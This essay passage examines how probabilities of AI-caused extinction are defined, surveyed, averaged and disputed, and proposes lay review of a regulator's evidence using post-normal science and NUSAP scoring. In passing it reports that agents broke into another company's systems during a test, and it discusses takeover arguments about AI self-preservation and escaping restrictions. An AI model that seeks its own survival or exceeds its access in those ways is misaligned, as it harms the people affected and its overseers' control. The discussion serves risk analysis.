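In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) find a larger value judgment in the term "existential risk". The most influential definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". For Bostrom, humanity also suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war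 that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology.

Suppose two specialists agree on every forecast. Both see a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, and an 8% chance that governments permanently halt AI and most other new technology, after which people live comfortably for as long as the planet is habitable. A specialist who uses Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe should report a 10% chance of one, while a specialist who counts only extinction should report 2%. Most of the 10% comes from the permanent halt, a policy that many people would choose in order to avoid extinction.

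Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs: that enhanced or digital successors to humans could have more valuable lives, that the right act maximises total well-being, and that the far future should dominate our decisions. They doubt that most people hold all three. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the second belief. Cremer and Kemp have less evidence about the general public and call for more. They acknowledge that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong.

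Their remedy is to study extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. If it works, it counts against entanglement, because it would remove the value judgment from the definition. It works well for extinction, which requires only a count of survivors, but less well for disempowerment, because calling influence "meaningful" both describes and evaluates it, as Putnam said of "cruel". Choosing an outcome is still a value judgment, but specialists don't have to make it for everyone else, because the regulator can ask for a separate estimate of each outcome and let the citizens decide how much each one matters.

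### The period and the policy

The choice of period is mostly a convention, provided that everyone states it. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would become about 54% by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would amount to only about 1.4% over the next ten years. Nobody thinks the risk is constant, but the calculation shows how much the meaning of an estimate depends on its period. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article says that the risk applies to "this decade", whereas Hubinger wrote of the next ten years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

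Choosing a very long or very short period can also involve a value judgment, because someone who cares only about people now alive has little reason to ask about the next thousand years. In 2023, AI Impacts asked the question with and without a time limit. The mean estimate was 16.2% with no limit and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 14.4% for the next 100 years. In the comments on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one reader thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away, so most respondents may have had a much shorter period in mind.

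Forecasters' assumptions about policy matter more to a regulator, because the regulator makes policy. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania argued that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to restrict AI. If so, nobody can use those forecasters' optimism to argue that restrictions are unnecessary.

Suppose a forecaster thinks strong safeguards are 80% likely, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% with them and 42% without them. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42%, or 10%. A regulator that considered 10% tolerable and dropped the safeguards would face a risk of 42%.

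Which policies governments will adopt is a hard empirical question. For the release decision, the regulator can avoid it by asking for a separate estimate under each option it is considering. Some forecasters already state their conditions. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

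Conditions are easy to lose, and their effect is hard to measure. When organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question, they added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 2023 mean. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk and answered more than two years later, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the added condition.

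### Who answers, and in what words

In a February 2026 survey before a summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 of the respondents gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A regulator can therefore get a figure well above 10% by asking a different group. Which group forecasts most accurately is an empirical question, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so the regulator has to assume which skill is relevant. AI Impacts asks people who know how to build AI, though the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how governments, armies and hospitals would respond.

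Critics disagree about which way the selection biases the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about the 2023 round, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. In the latest round, AI Impacts acknowledged that it had probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The response rate was about 10%, so any of these biases could be large.

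Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said that many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. He thought almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

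Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that 95% of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit partway through because they objected to it. That figure excludes people like Dietterich, who never started the survey.

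Part of Dietterich's complaint applies only weakly to the 10%, because the main question asks about "future AI advances" and doesn't tell respondents to assume a machine that can do everything. His doubt that they answered carefully is more serious, and AI Impacts' own results give it some support. In 2023 it asked the question about extinction and similar outcomes in four versions. Three had a median of 5%, and the fourth had 10%. AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust, which is fair if the finding is only that the median researcher gives at least 5%. But the version with the higher median asked about a narrower event, a catastrophe that happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Everyone who finished the survey answered two of the four versions, but nobody got both the narrower question and the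 broader one, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The result still suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

The wording can affect dates even more. In the latest round, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. Another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a person can consider a disaster fairly likely without naming it as their main concern.

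Writers can also change the meaning of a number when they report a survey's results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and readers objected. It then restored the original wording, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

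No wording of a survey question is neutral, but choosing one is mainly a measurement problem rather than a value judgment. Researchers can study it by varying the words and publishing every result, as AI Impacts did.

### How to combine the answers

The latest survey had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. The median would stay the same if everyone above it doubled their answer, so it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

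The combined estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the averaging method. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%, the mean is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999 for the first expert and 1 to 4 for the second. The square root of 999 times 4 is about 63, and odds of 1 to 63 correspond to a probability of about 1.6%.

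Researchers can test which method of combining experts' estimates predicts frequent events better, so the choice is partly empirical, but for an AI catastrophe they have to rely on results from other subjects, and the method becomes a convention. A regulator that considers each expert equally likely to be right, and wants to calculate an expected loss, should use the mean, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. If the regulator publishes only one combined figure, citizens can't tell whether the experts agreed. Hanania reports that a quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and citizens learn much more from this spread than from the median.

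### Assumptions that forecasters seldom state

Forecasters also rely on assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen, whatever question they are asked. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in academic papers on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and off-topic papers left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

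Many of the papers describe AI as a rival that overtakes humans, often using games such as chess as the model. Some tie the danger to machines becoming conscious, without evidence that they will. Others rely on accelerating growth or on tipping-point calculations that Bareis and colleagues consider speculative. Few discuss the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of the companies that own it, or how people and institutions would respond as the danger grew.

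Leaving out a factor can change the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that developers build AI capable of overpowering humanity, a 50% chance that it then has goals that conflict with ours, and a 25% chance that society then fails to stop it. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. A forecaster who never considers society's response in effect sets the last factor to 100% and gets 40%. One who trusts institutions enough to set it to 2.5% gets 1%.

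These are assumptions about facts, even if nobody can check them yet. Deciding which to examine is a value judgment, much like the one the regulator made when it wrote the remit. Bareis and colleagues make such judgments too. They want to turn attention from the worst imaginable outcomes to how companies use AI now, and they read the papers partly to find what was missing. They left out blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place, so their sample may lack the best arguments for high estimates. Their search also predates July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. That incident was far from a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation.

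### What forecasters disagree about

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and it published the results in 2023. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, but months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

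The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so disempowerment alone didn't count.

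The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the changes had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

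The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. To measure a crux, each person estimates how likely the event is and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. For example, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their likelihood, the two figures should average to the original 25%. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate and survive on their own. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

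This suggests that the two groups disagree less about the next few years than about the starting points for their reasoning. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants began from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. These are prior assumptions, which people hold before they consider the evidence and which determine how much it changes their minds.

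The concerned group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'. The gap nearly disappeared when the institute asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, reduce the population by at least half, or lead to very low well-being. This agreement is encouraging, but few people would put much trust in a forecast for the year 3000. The institute had also chosen participants because they disagreed, so the original gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

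*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division by another method. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 replies. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

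Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own survival. The least concerned people knew the least about such ideas, and Field suggests explaining the concepts better. But their lack of concern could also be why they knew less, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Academics and engineers answered differently from safety researchers, but only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from Field's own fellowship programme.

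Value judgments appear in these studies mainly when participants move from estimating the probability to saying what should be done about it. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own low estimates alarmingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies. They had much the same values as their opponents but a very different forecast. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, about half of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, but they disagreed about the best pace for AI over the next five years, with 34% favouring faster development, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. If the same people answered both questions, at least a sixth of them gave 10% or more and still didn't want to slow down. Some may have believed that a faster pace would be safer, which is a forecast, while others may have thought the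 benefits worth the risk.

The largest disagreements over the probability are therefore about prior assumptions. A citizens' vote can't settle these, and more research may not settle them before the decision. Earlier, it seemed safe to let specialists judge which explanation of a test result was simpler. It seems less safe to let them choose the prior assumptions, because that choice can change the estimated probability by a factor of more than 100.

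### Keeping the stakes out of the probability

Specialists who believe that facts and values can be kept separate have a good reply to much of this. A credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability, should depend only on the evidence. Being afraid of flying or having a large family doesn't make a crash more likely. The cut-off in the error-cost rule already reflects the stakes, so a specialist who also raises the probability because the outcome would be terrible counts them twice. If the evidence supports 0.5% and the cut-off is 1%, a specialist who reports 2% out of caution reverses the decision without telling anyone.

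The specialist can add that anyone can fix the definitions in advance. Choosing the question involves values, but once the regulator has specified "the death of every human being by 2100, if it permits release", the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone cares. Forecasters with different prior assumptions can state them and report the probability that follows from each.

This seems right about how forecasters should reason, and it rules out the crudest kind of entanglement, in which people adjust their beliefs to suit their hopes or fears. In a 2010 essay on climate models, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg offered a subtler argument, which applies even to modellers who never let the stakes affect their conclusions. Climate modellers have limited time and computing power, so they have to choose what to predict well. They have often given global average temperature priority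 over, for example, regional rainfall, partly because of what people wanted to know. Later modellers build on earlier models and inherit those priorities. Scientists estimate the uncertainty of a forecast partly by comparing the models with one another and with past observations, so the resulting probabilities depend on what earlier modellers considered important, and nobody can calculate what the probabilities would have been under different priorities.

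Something similar may be true of AI, although forecasters mostly rely on informal judgment rather than a shared family of models. Companies want to automate software development, so evaluators have produced years of data on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Nobody has comparable data on how well hospitals, power companies or governments would withstand an attack. Even an unbiased forecaster who follows the evidence will therefore have data showing a steep rise in the danger, very little data on the defences, and no formula for correcting the imbalance.

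The specialist can answer that missing evidence calls for a wider range, not a different conclusion. But to decide how much wider, the specialist would have to guess what the missing studies would have found. Biddle and Winsberg argue convincingly that past priorities affect present probability estimates. They don't show that the effect is large in any given case, or that deliberately putting values into the estimate would improve it. The regulator can ask specialists to list the kinds of evidence they wish they had.

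### Whether the estimates should inform policy

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar events have happened, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a theory of how objects move, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is subjective judgment, but forecasters' success with ordinary questions is weak evidence of their skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a government needs better grounds than this to restrict what people may do, and they recommended policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

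*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lends some support to the point about theory. The paper examines one argument for expecting extinction, that a powerful enough AI with even a slightly wrong goal would destroy what humans need to survive. A model that could test this argument would have to let the AI take apart almost anything around it and get around its restrictions, include an outcome that represents extinction, and still be simple enough for experts to solve. Present methods may be unable to meet all these conditions at once, so the danger could be "invisible" to science whether or not it is real. The lack of a good theory is therefore a reason to distrust both high and low estimates.

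A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, though its author is much more worried about AI than they are. It compares science to a court, which excludes even informative hearsay because strict rules protect everyone from error and bias. The author fears that governments that loosened the link between policy and science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. But meeting strict standards takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. There may be less time with AI. The author proposes keeping the standards and speeding up the research, since there are now thousands of examples of misbehaving agents to study.

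This answer is appealing but doesn't tell the regulator what to do about an application it has already received. A regulator that refuses to use any probability but permits release is still acting as if the risk were below its cut-off. Hinton seems to be in a similar position. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and, in the same interview, called 10% not unreasonable.

Whether the estimates are too unreliable depends on the decision. Suppose a minor precaution is justified if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is above 1 in 10,000. Both the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are far above that, so the regulator can act without deciding who is right. One of Hanania's readers made the same point, that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. But if the measure is a long ban on frontier development that is justified only above 5%, the two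 groups' estimates lead to opposite decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is strongest in this case, because the regulator would be imposing a heavy burden based on a number it couldn't defend to a reasonable sceptic. However, the loss would be greater still if the concerned group is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rule that out.

### The 10% estimate rewritten

Suppose the first draft of the factual brief says, "AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%." A version with its assumptions visible might read:

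In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published in six leading AI venues how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About one in ten replied. A quarter of them said 1% or less, half said 10% or more, and a quarter said 25% or more, with a mean of about 18%. AI Impacts set no time limit, did not specify what governments would do, and left respondents to decide what counted as similarly severe. Respondents did not have to give evidence, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check their answers against. In a smaller study in 2023, 22 forecasters estimated only the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse by 2100. The institute that ran the study had selected two groups because they disagreed, and their median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. The group with the lower median gave more weight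 to how slowly the world usually changes, and the other to what has happened to species that met a more intelligent one. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that releasing a particular model would cause a catastrophe.

The new version is much longer, and some citizens will remember only the 10%, so the regulator could print the range wherever it would otherwise print the median. Its last sentence matters most for the release decision, because the researchers were estimating the risk from all future AI, which would remain if the regulator refused this application. To apply the error-cost rule, the regulator needs to know how much release changes the risk. If specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% with release and 2.9% without it, the relevant figure is 0.1 percentage points, and the specialists should have to explain how they can tell two such similar numbers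 apart.

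## Opening the evidence to review by non-specialists

When specialists say they can tell a 3% chance of extinction from a 2.9% one, under the simple division of labour only other specialists can judge whether they have good grounds, and citizens accept the result. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, argue that for some decisions this arrangement fails to catch poor evidence. They want everyone with a stake in the decision to help judge the evidence, an approach they call post-normal science. The name contrasts with "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving, in which scientists manage uncertainty by habit and rarely mention values.

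### Two axes and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz place problems on a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis, systems uncertainty, is how hard it is to understand or manage a complex situation. At the lowest level, measurements are inexact, but standard statistical methods are enough. At the middle level, people doubt whether their theories or data are reliable and need skilled judgment. At the highest level, the uncertainty is irreducible and borders on ignorance. The vertical axis, decision stakes, covers the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. It runs from a single simple purpose, through a client's needs, to open conflict between groups with different aims.

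| Zone | Position on the axes | Who judges the quality of the work | Example from the regulator's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Both low | Specialists and the users of the results | Counting how many of ten laboratory steps the model described correctly |
| Professional consultancy | At least one moderate, neither high | Clients as well | Judging whether the tests resemble what an attacker would do |
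| Post-normal science | At least one high | Everyone with a stake | Estimating how much release raises the chance of an attack |

Some disagreements that might look like incompetence belong to the middle zone, where specialists rely on professional judgment. A patient can ask for a second opinion without insulting the doctor, and nobody should expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complex plant. Funtowicz and Ravetz think people would be less confused when scientists disagree about something that looks like applied science if they knew they were hearing professional judgments. In the post-normal zone, specialists still run routine tests and exercise professional judgment, but a wider community sets the problems and evaluates the solutions.

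High stakes alone can justify review by non-specialists, because a precise measurement may still be inadequate for the people who rely on it. The average concentration of a poison over a year may be adequate for general regulation, but it can hide short peaks or harm to unusually sensitive people. A parent whose child has asthma could reasonably tell the chemists that they measured the wrong thing. High uncertainty alone is also supposed to justify such review, because specialists then can't reliably tell good work from bad using routine methods or professional skill.

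The argument from stakes is the stronger of the two. A speculative theory of the early universe is highly uncertain, but outsiders would have little to add to its review and lose little if specialists misjudge it. Uncertainty seems to call for wider review only when somebody must act on the result. Funtowicz and Ravetz's best-known description of a post-normal problem combines four conditions: "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

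The release decision qualifies on either reading. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, finds that the probabilistic methods of other safety-critical industries have limited use for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot even list all the relevant harms, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. This is a serious problem for estimating a model's total risk, but a less serious one for estimating the risk of the feared biological attack, which specialists have already imagined. As for the stakes, patients who want new drugs have different purposes from people who would gain nothing and might die in an epidemic.

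### What extended peers contribute

In an extended peer community, everyone with a stake in an issue joins specialists in judging the quality of the evidence. Quality here means roughly fitness for purpose, the phrase ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, uses in its summary of a 2025 talk by Funtowicz. Specialists who review a research paper look mainly at the process that produced it. Funtowicz and Ravetz would also have reviewers examine the product, the people and the purpose. Few of the 100 citizens could check the statistics in a factual brief, but they could ask whether a figure helps with this decision, who pays the specialists, and whether a test that the developer designed to improve its product can support a claim about safety.

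This contradicts the simple division. Xiyue, for example, would have assemblies decide how much risk a society will accept, whereas Funtowicz and Ravetz would also have the people who bear the risk examine the evidence for it. They do not dispute specialists' expertise in its accepted field, but they question the quality of the work when governments use it in new contexts. On this view, a citizen cannot overrule the count of correct laboratory steps but can object that the count does not support the specialists' conclusion. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue for this because they think shutting critics out for a long time leads to disasters, not because of a general wish for more democracy.

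Extended peers can also bring "extended facts", which include anecdotes, informal surveys and official information published unofficially. Local residents first noticed the pattern of vague symptoms that doctors later recognised as Lyme disease. During the AIDS epidemic, patients, carers and activists challenged researchers' choice of problems and their evaluation of treatments. A drawback was that this made it harder to run trials in which some patients unknowingly received no treatment.

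In both examples, outsiders had experience that researchers lacked, but nobody has experienced an epidemic that AI helped to cause. Extended facts can still inform parts of the estimate. A laboratory technician may know how often a procedure fails for reasons that no manual mentions, and a nurse may know that a hospital has isolation beds but not enough staff for them. A leaked report of the developer's internal tests would also count. Such facts are more useful for finding a missing assumption than for estimating a number, because an anecdote shows that something can happen but not how often.

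### Applications to AI

AI has been described as a post-normal problem since at least 2018, when Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* called it a perfect example. In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), Amodio applies the idea to European law and argues that the EU AI Act contradicts itself. The Act recognises that AI is changeable and unpredictable, but it relies on risk categories, conformity assessments and industry-led technical standards, which all assume that someone can know and control the risks. The people who write the standards decide whose expertise matters and which harms regulators will see, and companies may succeed in presenting their own priorities as objective technical requirements. Amodio contrasts this with UNESCO's methods for assessing AI systems, which involve wider participation.

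Amodio's argument is legal and conceptual. It gives a good reason to look closely at who writes standards, but it is not evidence that extended peers would find risks that standards bodies miss. Amodio also acknowledges two obstacles. Competition makes companies and governments reluctant to admit uncertainty, and the companies that dominate AI keep much of their knowledge to themselves. This secrecy would seriously limit any lay review, because reviewers cannot judge evidence that the developer withholds.

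In a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave compatibly with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine included some substantive discussion of their limitations. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also classified all ten papers alone.

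Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research. It would require researchers to commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim and keep an up-to-date register of what they do not know. The code resembles post-normal science because Navaie wants affected communities to be able to inspect and contest research records, although other researchers would do most of the checking. When raters scored eight papers against the code, their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but it does not show that the code makes research more reliable. Neither Amodio nor Navaie compares lay review with review by specialists alone, so the regulator has to adapt the method from other fields.

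### Scoring the pedigree of a number

Funtowicz and Ravetz complained that many studies of industrial risk had to rely on guesses collected from experts as the best available numbers, and that computer models then turned these guesses into impressive results. To make the guesswork harder to overlook, they devised NUSAP, a notation that attaches a description of the uncertainty to each number. Funtowicz explains its five parts in a short online guide.

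Suppose the regulator's specialists still think the chance that release causes an attack is 1 in 1,000 if the main obstacle is knowledge, and 1 in 100,000 if it is laboratory skill. They report a figure midway between the two, a factor of 10 from each. In NUSAP it would look like this:

- **Numeral:** 1 in 10,000.
- **Unit:** the probability, over the five years after release, that the model causes an attack that kills at least a thousand people.
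- **Spread:** a factor of 10 in either direction.
- **Assessment:** possibly optimistic, because the specialists relied on a trial of an older model. This part holds a brief qualitative judgment.
- **Pedigree:** an evaluation of how the specialists produced the number and what the regulator will use it for.

The last three parts correspond to the three levels of uncertainty. Spread expresses inexactness, assessment expresses unreliability, and pedigree shows how close the number is to ignorance. Reviewers evaluate pedigree with a matrix that ranks, from best to worst, the ways each phase of the work could be done. They often score each phase from 0 to 4. The scores and the details of the work below are invented for illustration.

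| Phase | What would score 4 | What the specialists did | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of measure | Measuring the harm itself | Measured how well novices perform laboratory tasks | 1 |
| Data | A large trial of this model | Used one small trial of an older model | 2 |
| Theory | One well-tested account of what stops attackers | Averaged two rival accounts | 1 |
| Method | A standard method that another team has repeated with the same result | Collected separate estimates from six specialists under written rules | 2 |
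| Checking | Comparing the estimate with many past outcomes | Had no comparable attacks to use | 0 |

The total of 6 out of 20 would be a poor summary, because adding the scores treats all five weaknesses as equally important. The theory score matters most, because the decision depends on which of the two accounts is right. A larger trial could raise the score for data and perhaps for theory. The regulator can't raise the score for checking before the decision.

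A number's pedigree can change when someone uses it for another purpose. "Seven of ten steps correct" would score highly as a record of a test, but it would score badly on the choice of measure if someone used it to indicate how likely an attack is.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which assessors grade the knowledge behind a risk assessment as strong, moderate or weak. The grade helps decision-makers decide how to use the result, for example whether to collect more data first. It does not rate the assessors' work, and a careful team can get a weak grade because there was little to measure. The regulator should explain this before grading starts, or the specialists will have a reason to defend strong grades.

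David Wojick, a reader who commented on Funtowicz's guide, predicted that people would dispute NUSAP ratings as much as everything else. Supporters of a policy say the evidence is certain enough, and opponents say it is not. Funtowicz referred him to a 1990 book on the method. Wojick is probably right, but a dispute over whether to rate the data 2 or 3 is easier to examine than one over whether the specialists are trustworthy. If reviewers cannot agree on a score, the brief can give both.

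### Reviewing the factual brief

Eighteen reviewers could read the full draft brief so that the whole assembly doesn't have to. The regulator could draw 12 of them by lot from the assembly's 100 citizens and choose the other six for relevant experience that a random draw could easily miss. These six might include a laboratory technician, an infection-control nurse and a patient waiting for a treatment that the model might speed up. All 18 would declare any payments from the developer or its opponents, then spend two days on the draft before the assembly discusses it.

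The reviewers first question assumptions. The specialists attach a NUSAP description to each figure that could change the decision, ideally no more than five. The reviewers ask where each figure came from, what the specialists assumed and how the figure would change under a different assumption. The specialists must either amend the brief or explain in writing why they have not. Reviewers cannot change a figure themselves, however many of them dislike it, because "the facts are not subject to a vote" (*AI Risk Skepticism*, 2021).

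Any three reviewers can also ask to hear from an expert who disagrees with the brief. Denmark's consensus conferences are a partial precedent, since their lay panels had a say in which experts they questioned. The dissenting expert should identify the disputed claim, provide evidence, disclose funding and say what result would change their mind. The regulator should also report how common the expert's view is in the field, because hearing one expert from each side can make the field seem evenly split when only a small minority dissents.

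If the specialists' replies do not settle a dispute, they record it in the brief. An entry might read:

- **Disputed claim:** The main obstacle to an attack is laboratory skill, not knowledge.
- **For:** In a trial of models from mid-2025, few novices completed the core laboratory tasks with or without a model.
- **Against:** Newer models may be better at teaching laboratory skills, and an attacker could recruit someone who already has them.
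- **What would help settle it:** A trial of the new model with people who have some laboratory training.
- **Effect on the decision:** The estimate is 1 in 100,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 1,000 if it is false. Only the first is below the citizens' limit.

Entries like this belong near the front of the brief, where citizens will see them before relying on the figures. A dispute that could not change the decision can go in an appendix. The regulator does not have to wait for a recorded dispute to be resolved before acting. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of lead in petrol, where people eventually agreed that the health hazard was unacceptable although the evidence was inconclusive.

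The regulator could also ask reviewers and specialists to agree in advance what each possible result of a new trial would imply. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023), in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, describe a similar precaution in a study of whether an industrial source of pollution had contributed to disease in the Serchio valley in Tuscany. Residents worked with the researchers, and the participants discussed what the possible results would mean for policy before the study ended, because residents often suspect local institutions of bending results to fit decisions they have already made. The researchers had trouble getting ethical approval because the existing rules allowed only medical experts to handle biological samples. The study shows that such a collaboration is possible, but not that it produced better evidence than specialists would have alone.

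The reviewers cannot safely see all the evidence, because a full account of which laboratory steps the model described correctly might help an attacker. Navaie would let researchers withhold hazardous material if they list it, justify withholding it, explain how others can get access and state when they will reconsider. The regulator could follow these rules and have two outside scientists with security clearance read the withheld test results and answer the reviewers' questions as fully as they can. The lay review would still be weakest for the most dangerous evidence, because the reviewers would have to trust those scientists.

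### Disputes over axes, peers and authority

The sociologist Peter Weingart dismissed post-normal science in 1997 as old wine in new bottles, because it repeated earlier debates about how outside goals steer research. That would make it unoriginal but not mistaken. The sociologist Steven Yearley and others have made a more practical complaint, that its two axes, uncertainty and decision stakes, are too vague. Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote in 1993 that they did not need to map the decision stakes in detail, only to be able to identify the dominant ones. The boundaries also shift between accounts. In 1993, applied science required both uncertainty and stakes to be low. In Funtowicz's later guide, it is enough for either to be small, so a problem with low uncertainty and high stakes would be both normal and post-normal.

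Funtowicz replies that post-normal science does not aspire to become a method or a paradigm. This is a reasonable defence of a diagram meant to prompt thought, but the regulator has to decide when to pay for a lay review, and the developer may well place its own model where the diagram shows lower stakes and uncertainty. A more usable rule would reuse the test for default assumptions and open a figure to review whenever changing one of those assumptions would reverse the decision.

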